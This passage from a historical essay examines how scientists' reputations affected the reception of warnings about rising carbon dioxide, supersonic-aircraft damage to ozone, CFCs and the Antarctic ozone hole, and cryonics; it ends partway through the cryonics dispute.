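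The rise in carbon dioxide still needed proof. Charles David Keeling, a young geochemist in California, had found that the air in remote places contained almost the same amount of carbon dioxide everywhere, about 315 parts per million. In 1956 he proposed continuous measurements on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, to Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau. Keeling recalls in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2* that Wexler agreed to support the plan after a 15-minute interview. Other planners thought the instruments needlessly expensive, and the manufacturer did not claim that they were accurate enough.

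Measurements on Mauna Loa began in March 1958. By 1960 Keeling had reported a rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide, based mainly on two years of data from Antarctica. He later wrote that Callendar had expressed the idea convincingly but without solid evidence that carbon dioxide was increasing. The new data supported Callendar's claim of an increase but contradicted his 1958 argument that nearly all the fossil carbon dioxide stayed in the air. Keeling found that only about half of it did.

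### Money, recruits and better measurements

There is no sign that Callendar raised money for climate research or recruited anyone to do it full time. He had no students or laboratory. Working alone, he could collect other people's measurements and calculate with them, and by 1941 he had done most of what that approach allowed.

Callendar's successors had money, though funders rarely gave it because of global warming. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024), a smog research foundation created by car and oil companies paid for Keeling's first survey. The Atomic Energy Commission supported him because it wanted to know about isotopes in the air, and further money came from the International Geophysical Year, a large scientific programme in 1957 and 1958. When that ran low, Suess gave up about ten thousand dollars of his own allocation to keep the measurements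 going, whereas Callendar had no colleague who could do this for him.

Better measurements seem to have mattered more than the prestige of the people presenting them. Arrhenius had prestige but failed to persuade the experts, and Revelle's 1957 paper attracted little interest when it appeared. With the new absorption data and Keeling's record of steadily rising carbon dioxide, scientists could directly answer two of the main objections, though leading climatologists such as Helmut Landsberg and Hubert Lamb were still doubtful around 1970. Well-placed scientists were essential mainly because they could fund the measurements.

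Some of this could have happened earlier. Keeling made his first accurate readings with glass flasks, liquid nitrogen and a pressure gauge adapted from a 1916 design, so a good chemist could probably have started taking such readings soon after Callendar's paper. Callendar might have found such a chemist if he had been a professor, and this is the most plausible disadvantage of his being an outsider. But Arrhenius was a professor, and the measurement of carbon dioxide in the air still stagnated for decades after Ångström's experiment.

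## Supersonic aircraft and ozone: James McDonald and Harold Johnston

In 1971 two American scientists warned that a planned fleet of supersonic airliners would thin the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist who also investigated reports of unidentified flying objects (UFOs), gave Congress this warning in early March. Harold Johnston, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, published his in *Science* that August. A congressman used McDonald's UFO research to attack his judgment, whereas Johnston's paper helped start a large federal research programme. The two warnings came only five months apart, while Callendar's successors had twenty years of new data, so this case offers a better chance to see how a scientist's reputation affects the response to a warning.

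### From exhaust to skin cancer

The US government was paying for two prototypes of the supersonic transport, and the manufacturers planned to sell 500 to 800 aircraft. These would cruise at about 20 kilometres, in the stratosphere, where the air is very dry and mixes slowly with the air below. Their exhaust could stay there for a year or two.

Each kilogram of fuel would produce 1.25 kilograms of water vapour. McDonald argued that reactive fragments of this water would destroy ozone, letting more ultraviolet light reach the ground and causing more skin cancer. *The Supersonic Transport* (Chatham and Huddle, 1971), a Library of Congress study, summarised the figures that Congress heard. The fleet would raise the stratosphere's water vapour by 7 to 10 per cent, which might remove 1 or 2 per cent of the ozone. For 800 aircraft, estimates of extra skin cancers in the United States ranged from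 10,000 a year to a doubling of the national rate.

Others had connected the aircraft with ozone before McDonald, whose main contribution was the link to skin cancer. In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired President Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality, told a congressional committee that water from 500 aircraft could destroy a fraction of the ozone. That December a scientist named Harrison published a calculation that put the loss at about 3 per cent.

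Scientists took McDonald's argument seriously enough to answer it. An official of the National Cancer Institute supported his reasoning, and his allies put letters from other researchers into the *Congressional Record*. Twelve said that evaluating his questions would require more research. Five agreed only with the least controversial step, that more ultraviolet light would mean more skin cancer.

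Chatham and Huddle were sceptical on physical grounds. They calculated that large thunderstorms put about 500 times as much water into the stratosphere each day as the fleet would, and the stratosphere stayed dry anyway. They added that the ozone over any one place varies by at least 10 per cent from day to day. Both points were weaker than they looked. Storms put most of their water into the bottom of the stratosphere, where it can escape more easily than exhaust released at 20 kilometres. Daily variation in ozone is not comparable to a permanent loss, because it averages out over a lifetime in the sun.

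Their best objection was that stratospheric water had apparently risen by 50 per cent in five years while ozone had increased, so the models must be leaving out something important. They used the same reasoning against Callendar's theory, arguing that the carbon dioxide models must also be wrong because carbon dioxide was rising while the Earth was cooling slightly.

### The UFO testimony

McDonald was a professor of meteorology at the University of Arizona and a senior physicist at its Institute of Atmospheric Physics, so he belonged to the discipline that would judge his claims about water in the stratosphere. But he had also spent years trying to persuade scientists to study UFOs. Stepkowski and Giglio, introducing a dissertation about this campaign, describe him as the organiser of a 1968 symposium on UFOs before a House of Representatives committee. In his testimony there, *Statement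 by Dr. James E. McDonald*, he complained that scientists around the world tended to regard the UFO problem as nonsense.

When McDonald appeared at the House Appropriations Committee's *Civil Supersonic Aircraft Development (SST)* (1971) hearings, Silvio Conte, a Republican member from Massachusetts, read from this testimony to cast doubt on him as a witness.

McDonald's views on UFOs were poor evidence about ozone, since Train and Harrison had already made most of the argument and neither relied on his word. But members of Congress could not check the chemistry themselves, so it was natural for them to ask whether he had good judgment. The attack had no obvious effect on the result, as the House voted the way he wanted within weeks. It may have hurt him more among scientists and journalists, but he died that June, so he had little time to recover from it or to improve his calculations.

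### Johnston and nitrogen oxides

Jet engines also produce nitric oxide (NO), because their heat makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. Johnston knew this chemistry well. He had studied the reaction between ozone and nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) as a doctoral student in 1945. In the stratosphere the two nitrogen oxides can destroy ozone (O₃) in a cycle:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

Net result: O + O₃ → 2 O₂

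The single oxygen atom (O) comes from sunlight splitting ozone or ordinary oxygen, and would otherwise usually join an oxygen molecule to make ozone. The second reaction regenerates the nitric oxide, which can then destroy another ozone molecule. Nitric oxide is therefore a catalyst, and a little of it destroys a lot of ozone. Johnston wrote in *Pollution of the Stratosphere* that such catalysts can be very active even at one part per 10,000 of ozone.

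Nobody in 1971 could calculate how the exhaust would spread, so Johnston borrowed an approach from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that deals with systems too complicated to follow in detail. He used what was known as rigorously as he could and tried a wide range of values for the rest. *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft* (Johnston, Prather and Watson, 1991), a NASA review that consists mainly of Johnston's own history of the subject, gives this account.

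Engineers from General Electric had said that the engines would emit 42 grams of nitric oxide per kilogram of fuel. Johnston's main estimate used only about a third of that, 15 grams. The fleet would burn 77 billion kilograms of fuel a year, which gives

77 billion kg × 15 g/kg ≈ 1.2 million tonnes of nitric oxide a year

or 1.8 million tonnes if counted as nitrogen dioxide. He assumed that it stayed up for two years and spread evenly around the globe. He then tried six different depths for the polluted layer, from 1 to 16 kilometres above and below the flight path. The ozone loss ranged from 3 to 23 per cent, and he settled on 13 per cent, plus or minus 10. Near the busiest routes, where he allowed for ten times the average pollution, the loss could reach 50 per cent.

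These losses are much larger than those McDonald estimated, though they come from a much smaller part of the exhaust, because the stratosphere naturally contains so little nitrogen oxide. The fleet would have increased the stratosphere's water vapour by perhaps a tenth, but later estimates of the natural supply of nitrogen oxides imply that the aircraft would have roughly doubled that supply.

### How experts responded to Johnston

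On 18 and 19 March 1971, a Department of Commerce advisory board brought experts together in Boulder, Colorado, to discuss the aircraft's environmental effects. Meteorologists described how slowly the stratosphere mixes, and other speakers covered the reactions between water and ozone. At the end, somebody proposed a motion that "the effect of nitrogen oxides on ozone may not be neglected". According to Johnston's history, the meeting voted it down by a large margin. His report for his Berkeley laboratory, *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides*, seems to be a reply, since its summary ends with the statement, quotation marks included, that the effect may not "be neglected".

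Paul Crutzen, a meteorologist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, had proposed in 1970 that nitrogen oxides control much of the natural ozone balance, but nobody at Boulder mentioned this. The experts overlooked him even though he had the right credentials and had published in the Royal Meteorological Society's journal, which had also published Callendar. Meteorologists had similarly overlooked Hulburt's calculation of warming from carbon dioxide. In 1971 Crutzen published calculations for aircraft that were similar to Johnston's but less extensive.

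Johnston's paper was controversial when it appeared, according to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *Harold S. Johnston*. But opinion changed quickly, and in October 1972 Science News' *SST and the Ozone Layer* (1972) reported that a National Academy of Sciences panel had found his conclusions credible. The panel accepted the danger after seeing a detailed calculation, which the experts at Boulder did not have when they dismissed nitrogen oxides. Johnston's standing probably helped get the calculation read, though it had not been enough to win a vote of specialists on the general idea.

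### The federal study and its revisions

In the autumn of 1971 Congress told the Department of Transportation to study the problem and finish by the end of 1974. The resulting Climatic Impact Assessment Program cost about $20 million. Its scientists measured several nitrogen compounds in the stratosphere, many for the first time, and confirmed Crutzen's proposal about the natural balance. Other researchers measured reaction rates, built the first serious computer models of stratospheric chemistry, and estimated what ozone loss would cost society.

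An MIT model in the programme used the same emissions as Johnston and gave a global ozone loss of 12 per cent, almost exactly his central estimate. Its worst local loss was 25 per cent, half of Johnston's. The programme recommended engines that emit one sixtieth as much nitrogen oxide.

The study also found that the effect of nitrogen oxides on ozone depends on altitude. Low in the atmosphere, they react with methane and make ozone, as they do in city smog. Higher up, they destroy it. The programme put the changeover at about 13 kilometres, well below where the aircraft would fly. Around 1978, new laboratory measurements of reactions involving fragments of water molecules moved it above 20 kilometres in the models, which for about two years predicted that supersonic aircraft would increase ozone. In an assessment for NASA, Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues calculated that 100 aircraft would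 increase ozone by between 0.03 and 0.12 per cent, and concluded that realistic fleets were no cause for concern.

Chemists then repeated the measurements with better methods, and the changeover moved back down to between 12 and 14 kilometres. From 1980 the models again predicted a loss, and by 1988 one of them gave about the same loss as it had in 1974. A more detailed model in 1989 put the global loss at 7.6 per cent for Johnston's original emissions at 19.5 kilometres. It put the loss at 0.7 per cent if the same aircraft flew three kilometres lower. The IPCC's *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* still predicted that supersonic aircraft would reduce ozone.

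McDonald was right that the aircraft threatened the ozone layer, but the same calculations showed that he was wrong about why. Water vapour from the full fleet would reduce ozone by only 0.09 per cent, at most a tenth of the loss that Congress heard about in 1971. When the model included both pollutants, the water slightly reduced the damage from nitrogen oxides.

Johnston got the chemistry right, but the close match between his 13 per cent and later figures was partly luck, given how much the models changed in between. The models also left out reactions on the surface of cloud particles, which scientists discovered while explaining the Antarctic ozone hole and which could raise or lower the estimate. Nobody has been able to test the prediction directly, because airlines flew only 13 Concordes, the Anglo-French supersonic airliners, far too few to affect the world's ozone.

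### Why the aircraft lost its funding

Most of the opposition to the American supersonic aircraft predated McDonald's and Johnston's warnings and had little to do with ozone, so it would be wrong to credit either or both men with stopping it. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter in *Advice and Dissent* that shares its title with the Library of Congress study, traces the campaign to the sonic boom, airport noise and cost. In 1964 the government subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, and more than a quarter of the residents polled afterwards did not think they could learn to live with them. In 1970 fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, published statements against the project.

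The House approved the money in 1970 by 176 votes to 172. In December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41, three months before McDonald testified. Congress then kept the project going with temporary funding, which the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023) says ran out on 31 March 1971. A new vote was therefore due that month regardless of McDonald's testimony. The House voted on 18 March, the day the Boulder meeting opened, before Johnston had published anything about the aircraft.

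Fear of damage to the stratosphere helped make the aircraft a national issue, but the chapter concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. On 12 March one senator attacked the project in the Congressional Record (1971) over jobs, productivity and the likely number of passengers, and promised to avoid "ecological extremism".

### What the comparison can show

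McDonald and Johnston differed in too many other ways for their reputations to explain what happened to their warnings. Johnston had a stronger mechanism, a larger predicted ozone loss, a paper that chemists could check, and decades to defend it. Soon after the hearings, two chemists reported that the key reaction in McDonald's mechanism, between ozone and fragments of water molecules, hardly happened. Their measurement was wrong, but at the time it gave people a good reason, unrelated to McDonald's work on UFOs, to prefer Johnston's argument.

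McDonald is easier to compare with Train, because both testified to Congress about water vapour and ozone, less than a year apart. Train was a lawyer and former tax judge, though he brought a geophysicist with him. According to an aide to Senator William Proxmire, who led the opposition to the aircraft, Train's testimony gave a "stamp of seriousness" to worries that people had previously dismissed as scare stories. McDonald knew far more about the atmosphere, but he had to answer questions about UFOs. Train was also a senior official contradicting his own administration, which made him hard to ignore, and he gave no alarming estimate of cancer cases that critics could attack. Even so, members of Congress seem to have responded more to the witness's position and public image than to his knowledge.

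## Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that these gases would destroy part of the ozone layer. In 1985 a small British team led by Joseph Farman reported that spring ozone over one of its Antarctic stations had fallen by about a third. Two years later, governments agreed to restrict CFCs.

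Rowland and Molina had doctorates and university posts, but neither had worked on the atmosphere before their CFC research. Farman had a first degree and a government job. James Lovelock, who had shown that CFCs were spreading around the world, had a doctorate but worked from home. All four were much closer to the scientific establishment than DeHaven was, so a lack of qualifications can explain only a little of the resistance they met.

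### Lovelock's measurements

In 1957 Lovelock, then at a government medical institute in London, invented the electron capture detector. A radioactive source inside it releases electrons, which carry a small current through a gas. Molecules containing chlorine readily capture electrons, so even a trace of a CFC makes the current fall. In the 1960s Lovelock gave up his salaried post and lived on consultancy and inventions. SourceWatch's *James Lovelock* describes him as "freelance" rather than the usual "independent", because he worked for big business and the security services.

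Lovelock detected a CFC in the air over Ireland and wondered how far it had spread. In 1971 and 1972 he took his detector from Britain to Antarctica on a research ship and found the gas in all of his approximately 50 samples. He later recalled that reviewers had rejected his grant application and that he paid part of the cost himself. The reviewers seem to have thought the measurement was pointless, rather than that Lovelock was unqualified, but a professor with a laboratory budget could have paid for it without their approval.

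Other chemists quickly accepted the measurements, and two groups published similar ones in 1973. Lovelock's interpretation was less successful. He thought the gases would be useful for tracing air movements because nothing seemed to destroy them, and he wrote in *Nature* that their presence "constitutes no conceivable hazard". He later said he had meant that they were not toxic. That was true at concentrations of less than one part in ten billion, but he had not asked what would eventually happen to the gases.

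His position outside the universities doesn't explain this mistake. Hardly any professional atmospheric scientist had thought about CFCs in the stratosphere either, even though Johnston's warning about aircraft exhaust had been in print since 1971.

### The chlorine cycle

Rowland was a radiochemist, and the US Atomic Energy Commission had paid for his research since 1956. Rowland (1987) recalls proposing to the Commission in 1973 that he extend this work to the fate of CFCs in the air. Molina joined him that year as a postdoctoral researcher. Rowland's record in radiochemistry thus helped him get money to enter a new field, which Callendar never managed.

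Rowland and Molina began from Lovelock's finding that the amount of CFCs in the air roughly matched the total industry had ever made, which meant that nothing near the ground could be removing them quickly. The gases hardly dissolve in water, and the light that reaches the lower atmosphere does not break them up. But at 20 to 40 kilometres, above much of the ozone, shorter-wavelength ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off them. Rowland and Molina calculated that an average molecule would last 40 to 150 years before this happened, and that if production stayed constant, the gases would build up to 10 to 30 times their existing level.

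The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle like the one Johnston had described for nitrogen oxides:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine catalyzes ozone destruction, as nitric oxide does in Johnston's cycle. It can be more efficient than nitric oxide because its oxide, ClO, reacts with oxygen atoms six times faster than nitrogen dioxide does.

Molina and Rowland could estimate the size of the danger without a full model of the ozone layer. In 1972 the world produced about 0.8 million tonnes of the two main CFCs. If production stayed at that level, the same quantity would eventually break down each year. Averaged over the whole Earth, about 23 million molecules would break down per second above each square centimetre of the surface, releasing about 50 million chlorine atoms, two or three from each molecule. A model published earlier in 1974 had calculated that aircraft releasing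 nitric oxide at that rate would remove 6 per cent of the ozone. The comparison was rough, because chlorine spends much of its time locked up in hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone. But it suggested that spray cans, which were already in use, posed a danger comparable to that of a large fleet of supersonic aircraft.

The gases would also take years to rise into the stratosphere, so ozone loss would keep growing for some time after production stopped, and recovery would take decades. Anyone who waited for a measurable loss before acting would face a larger one later. Rowland and Molina also warned that they had considered only reactions between gases, and that almost nothing was known about what chlorine did on the surface of particles.

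Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had found the chlorine cycle earlier in 1973, while studying sources such as rocket exhaust and volcanoes. Rowland says that their work was not yet in print when he and Molina found the cycle for themselves. By late 1987 other papers had cited Rowland and Molina's *Nature* paper 510 times and Stolarski and Cicerone's 170 times. Reputation probably explains little of this difference, since Rowland and Molina had identified a large and growing source of chlorine, which made the cycle important.

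### The dispute with industry

*Nature* published the paper in June 1974, and according to Rowland it passed almost unnoticed. He and Molina then wrote a 150-page report for the Atomic Energy Commission and took five copies to the American Chemical Society's meeting that September. The society held a press conference, newspapers across the country covered the story, and within weeks the two men had given out about 250 more copies.

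The National Academy of Sciences set up an emergency panel in October, and Rowland was one of its five members. The chairman, Don Hunten, suggested publishing the report as a review article. Because Hunten and others had already read it, he and the journal's editor agreed to treat it as refereed, and it appeared as *Chlorofluoromethanes in the environment* (Rowland and Molina, 1975). Scientific leaders were treating Rowland as a colleague less than two years after he entered the field.

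The manufacturers had a great deal to lose. Du Pont, the largest, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, while its chairman dismissed the theory as science fiction. An executive at an aerosol company suggested that the KGB was behind the criticism. The companies could also quote scientists with better credentials in atmospheric science than Rowland and Molina. In 1975 the industry sponsored an American tour by Richard Scorer, a professor at Imperial College London who had worked on air pollution, and he ridiculed the theory. Lovelock, by then a Fellow of the Royal Society, also called for caution and complained that Rowland was behaving like a missionary.

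Rowland is often said to have received few invitations to speak to chemistry departments or industry groups for about a decade afterwards. This claim rests largely on recollection, and nobody seems to have counted the invitations. If the claim is right, he lost standing mainly in his own discipline, which had close ties to the chemical industry. The reason was probably more his call for a ban on CFCs in spray cans than his inexperience in meteorology. The National Academy still elected him a member in 1978, and in 1983 he shared the Tyler Prize, a major environmental award, with Molina and Johnston.

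### The National Academy's review

The Academy's full review came out in September 1976, several months late because of a discovery by Rowland and Molina themselves. Chlorine monoxide and nitrogen dioxide can combine to form chlorine nitrate, which does not destroy ozone. Chemists had assumed that sunlight would break it up almost immediately. Early in 1976 Rowland's group reported that it lasts much longer, so more of the chlorine would be inactive at any given time. Predictions of ozone loss fell sharply, and for a while some models showed almost none.

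After further calculations, the Academy estimated that releases at the 1973 rate would eventually remove about 7 per cent of the ozone, with a likely range of 2 to 20 per cent. It concluded that some regulation would almost certainly be necessary but that the government could wait up to two years for better measurements. *The New York Times* reported that scientists backed controls on aerosols, while *The Washington Post* reported that they opposed a ban.

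After this review, the theory was much harder to dismiss as science fiction, and the debate shifted to how large the ozone loss would be and how long governments could safely wait. Within weeks of the review, American regulators announced that they would phase out CFCs in most spray cans. The ban took effect in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone.

Estimates of the eventual ozone loss kept changing. The Academy put it at about 16 per cent in 1979 and at 2 to 4 per cent in 1984, and a loss of a few per cent over many decades did not seem urgent. Most of Europe had not banned the spray cans, other uses of CFCs were growing, and Du Pont had cut back its search for substitutes.

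### The readings from Halley Bay

Joseph Farman studied natural sciences at Cambridge on a scholarship, according to McDonagh in *Tribute to scientist who discovered hole in ozone layer*. He graduated in 1953 and worked on guided missiles for three years at the aircraft company de Havilland before joining what became the British Antarctic Survey, The Independent reports. He had gone into industry instead of doing a doctorate. By 1985 he had been studying the Antarctic atmosphere for nearly thirty years, so he was an outsider only to the small group who built computer models of the ozone layer.

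The Survey had measured ozone since the International Geophysical Year of 1957 and 1958, using Dobson spectrophotometers, which compare the strength of sunlight at different ultraviolet wavelengths to work out how much ozone is overhead. The work was dull, and officials at times derided it, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Farman discovered hole in ozone layer* (2013). But the Survey kept paying for it, and in 1976 it put Farman in charge of its physics section so that he could concentrate on ozone.

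The British Antarctic Survey's ozone readings had piled up on sheets of paper. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* describes how Jonathan Shanklin, a 24-year-old physicist who answered a job advertisement in 1977, was assigned to check and correct them. He planned a graph for an open day at the Survey's headquarters to reassure visitors that ozone had not changed, but the spring values had fallen.

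The October average for ozone at Halley Bay was about 300 Dobson units until the early 1970s and about 200 by 1984. (One hundred units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ordinary surface temperature and pressure.) The team suspected that the ageing instrument was faulty and sent another, which also gave low readings. Ozone also fell at their Argentine Islands station, much further north, but by less.

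Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, criticised the models directly. Recent forecasts of small losses came from calculations for a latitude of 30° north, and people had accepted them by default as estimates for the whole world. The team saw no sign of change in the winds of the lower stratosphere. They suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic unusually sensitive to chlorine, although they had the details of the chemistry wrong. They did not call their finding an ozone hole (*Joseph Farman 1930 2013*, 2013), a phrase that came later.

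### Why the satellite data did not come first

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. Its software marked any reading below 180 Dobson units as a probable error, because nobody had ever reliably recorded so little ozone, but it kept those readings, contrary to a popular story that it threw them away. In 1984 NASA's scientists noticed that many of the marked readings came from Antarctica in October 1983. They compared them with readings from a ground instrument at the South Pole, which gave about 300 units. The ground readings were wrong, but they gave the scientists a sensible reason to doubt the satellite. The scientists were preparing to present the low values at a conference when the British paper appeared.

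The satellite team's maps then confirmed the loss. Between 1979 and 1985, the lowest values in the October ozone averages fell by about 40 per cent, and the highest values in the surrounding ring fell by 20 per cent. Jones and Shanklin (1995) note in *Continued decline of total ozone over Halley, Antarctica, since 1985* that the satellite data showed the loss extended across Antarctica. This mattered because an unusual pattern of winds could have caused the low readings at two ground stations.

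NASA had far more money and prestige than Farman's British team, but the team had nearly thirty years of readings from the same place. NASA's satellite had been operating for only a few years, and its staff had no older Antarctic readings of their own to compare with a low one. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had also measured unusually low spring ozone at Syowa station in 1982. He presented the result at a conference in Greece in 1984, but it attracted little attention. He worked for a national meteorological institute, so his credentials were at least as good as Farman's, but he reported only about a year of measurements and did not connect them with CFCs.

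### Finding the cause

Scientists soon had three main explanations for the loss. One was that the circulation had changed and ozone-poor air was rising from below. Bowman (1986) concluded from the satellite data that changes in the circulation had contributed. Another was that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which then sank and destroyed the ozone. The third was that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone. To do so at the rate observed each September, nearly all of the chlorine had to be active, but it should have been mostly bound in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate.

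The solution lay in the reactions on particles that Rowland and Molina had been unable to assess in 1974. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, proposed in 1986 that the two inactive compounds react with each other on the surface of the thin clouds that form in the polar winter:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the cloud particles, so little nitrogen dioxide is left to bind the chlorine again. When the Sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine molecules (Cl₂) into atoms. Rowland was one of the paper's four authors, so by then he was working directly with atmospheric scientists.

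Another difficulty was that the 1974 cycle needs single oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica in spring. Molina and his wife Luisa, also a chemist, helped to solve this in 1987 with laboratory work on a different cycle. In this cycle, two ClO molecules join, sunlight breaks up the pair, and both chlorine atoms are freed to react with more ozone. The cycle turns two ozone molecules into three oxygen molecules (2 O₃ → 3 O₂) without needing single oxygen atoms.

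The three explanations predicted different things about the air inside the hole. If air was rising from below, it should contain a lot of nitrous oxide, a gas that comes from the ground. If the Sun was responsible, there should be plenty of nitrogen oxides. The chlorine theory required a lot of ClO and very little nitrogen dioxide. In August and September 1987 NASA flew two research aircraft into the region from Punta Arenas in Chile. They found little nitrous oxide, few nitrogen oxides, and about a hundred times the normal amount of ClO.

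On a flight in late August, ClO was already high inside the region of cold air, but most of the ozone was still there. By the middle of September much of the ozone had gone, and at the edge of the region ozone fell almost exactly where ClO rose. The timing and location of the loss were very strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. Winds still mattered, because they isolate the cold air and help determine how large the hole grows each year.

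### The Montreal Protocol and the Nobel Prize

Governments were already planning to negotiate limits on CFCs when Farman's paper came out in May 1985. Two months earlier, they had signed the Vienna Convention, a general agreement to protect the ozone layer. American diplomats later said that the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs, had deliberately left the ozone hole out of their case because nobody yet knew its cause. The British Antarctic Survey's obituary, *Tributes to ozone hole expert* (2013), is therefore too simple in crediting Farman's results with starting the protocol.

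Countries adopted the Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the aircraft were still flying, and 24 signed it that month, according to Modern Building Services' *Scientist whose work led to phase out of CFCs dies*. It required them to freeze and then halve their use of the main CFCs. The flights could therefore have had little effect on the first version of the treaty, but they probably had much more effect on what followed. Du Pont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to end production.

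The discovery of the ozone hole very likely helped the negotiations. Governments could easily postpone action when theory predicted losses of a few per cent, but the public had now seen maps of a much larger loss. However, the United States had banned CFC spray cans seven years before Farman's paper, which suggests that governments would have taken some further action without the discovery.

In 1995 Rowland and Molina shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Crutzen, who had explained the role of nitrogen oxides. Farman, Lovelock and Johnston did not receive a share. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that a 2022 international assessment projected the Antarctic ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by around 2066. NOAA (2026) still considered the layer on track to recover later this century after unusual weather produced the seventh-largest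 hole in 48 years of records.

### Credentials, replication and surprise

Rowland's credentials mattered most in the autumn of 1974, when they helped him get an audience at the chemists' annual meeting, a seat on the Academy's panel and quick publication. An unknown inventor with the same calculation would probably have had none of these. But the *Nature* paper, published months earlier under Rowland's name, drew little response until journalists took up the story, so his reputation alone was not enough. Scorer and Lovelock were wrong, but their credentials gave the manufacturers respectable reasons for delay.

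Replication was more important for the British team. Farman had only modest standing among the modellers, and the loss he reported was far larger than any model had predicted, so they had good reason to suspect an error. They didn't have to rely on his data alone, because NASA already had independent measurements and could check them within months. If nobody else had been measuring ozone over Antarctica, the dispute over his instruments might have lasted for years.

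The surprise also made the result more convincing. The Survey had not set up its instruments to test the theory about CFCs, and Shanklin had expected to show that nothing had changed, so it was hard to accuse the team of finding what it wanted. The size of the loss also helped, because a fall of a third at one station was easier to distinguish from natural variation than a loss of a few per cent worldwide would have been. Chlorine explained the loss better than the alternatives partly because Rowland, Molina and others had spent a decade working out the chemistry. Without that work, the hole would still have alarmed people, but they would have taken longer to connect it to spray cans and refrigerators.

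## Cryonics and the cryobiologists

Robert Ettinger (1918–2011) taught physics at a college in Michigan and had no medical training. In *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964) he proposed freezing people as soon as they died, in the hope that doctors in a later century could revive them. Cryobiologists were the experts best placed to judge this idea, and in 1982 their professional society gave itself the power to expel members who promoted it. Drafts, letters and records of votes survive from the dispute, so it is easier than usual to see whether the experts objected to the founder, his idea or his followers' actions.

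### Ettinger's proposal

At −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, chemical change almost stops, so a frozen body can be stored for centuries. Ettinger accepted that the freezing methods of his day did serious damage. He argued that medicine that could cure whatever had killed the patient might also repair this damage, and that a dead person had nothing to lose by trying. EBSCO dates the first cryonics organisation, Evan Cooper's Life Extension Society, to 1963. A group in California froze the first patient in 1967.

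Cryobiologists preserve something, warm it up and check whether it still works. They had succeeded with human sperm by 1953, when frozen sperm first led to a successful pregnancy, and with human eggs in the 1980s. Whole organs were much harder. A cryobiologist counts a kidney that doesn't work after thawing as a failure, but a cryonicist thinks a patient can still be saved as long as enough of the brain's structure survives for someone to repair it one day. Cryobiologists can measure the damage, but they have no special knowledge of what medicine will be able to repair in two hundred years.

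### Early help from cryobiologists

*Cold War* (Darwin 1991) is the most detailed history of the dispute. Mike Darwin ran cryonics organisations, took part in many of the events he describes, and warned readers that he was one of the "generals". Newsletters of the time and the Society for Cryobiology's bylaws confirm much of the formal history, but Darwin is the only source for many of the private conversations.

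Not all cryobiologists were hostile to cryonics at first. In July 1968 the Cryonics Society of New York had no warning before it had to freeze its first patient. Its secretary telephoned the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe, who gave him practical advice on chemicals and temperatures. That December Rowe wrote to wish Ettinger continued success. Rowe later edited the journal *Cryobiology* and often told reporters that reviving a frozen person would be like turning hamburger back into a cow.

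Others took money or lent their names. John Baust, a future president of the Society for Cryobiology, accepted a grant from two Texas millionaires for research related to cryonics. Armand Karow took money from the New York group for his work on freezing rat hearts and wrote a column for its newsletter. In March 1969 he was one of five cryobiologists on the cryonics societies' scientific advisory council.

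Within about a year, according to Darwin, colleagues had pressed all five to resign. They criticised Karow for naming the New York group as a source of funds. Karow told Darwin he thought he had lost a place on the journal's editorial board because of the connection, and that he had learned his lesson.

Ettinger's lack of credentials evidently did not stop these people from helping. A shortage of money may have done more harm. In 1974 another cryobiologist, Jerome Sherman, offered to test how well existing freezing methods worked, but the cryonicists turned him down because they couldn't pay for the tests. Ettinger and other early cryonicists believed that enough research money would have bought the cryobiologists' support, or at least their silence.

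### The 1981 talk and the 1982 bylaw

In June 1981 Darwin attended the Society's annual meeting in St Louis. Sherman, who was chairing a session, unexpectedly invited him to speak about cryonics. Darwin showed about 15 people slides of the surgery and chemicals involved, and several stayed for nearly an hour to ask questions. Rumours then spread that he had shown corpses' heads being cut off. An unnamed cryobiologist told him that the Society's officers were frightened of what would have happened if a reporter had been in the room, and that this led to the ban.

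The talk can't have caused the hostility, although the Society's president, Harold Meryman, produced a draft policy on "cadaver freezing" less than three months later. Meryman had written in 1978 that he found the goal of freezing humans "deeply disturbing", and in 1980 another cryobiologist had urged California's funeral regulators to stop cryonics.

Darwin exaggerates at least one episode from this period. He writes that Meryman threatened a manufacturer with a boycott unless it stopped selling storage vessels to cryonicists, and that for nearly a decade no group could buy a reliable one. His source for the threat is an unnamed manager. Darwin's own newsletter, Cryonics (1983), shows that the company no longer supplied the vessels, but it also reports that the cryonics organisation Alcor had obtained a very similar one and that the problem was more or less solved.

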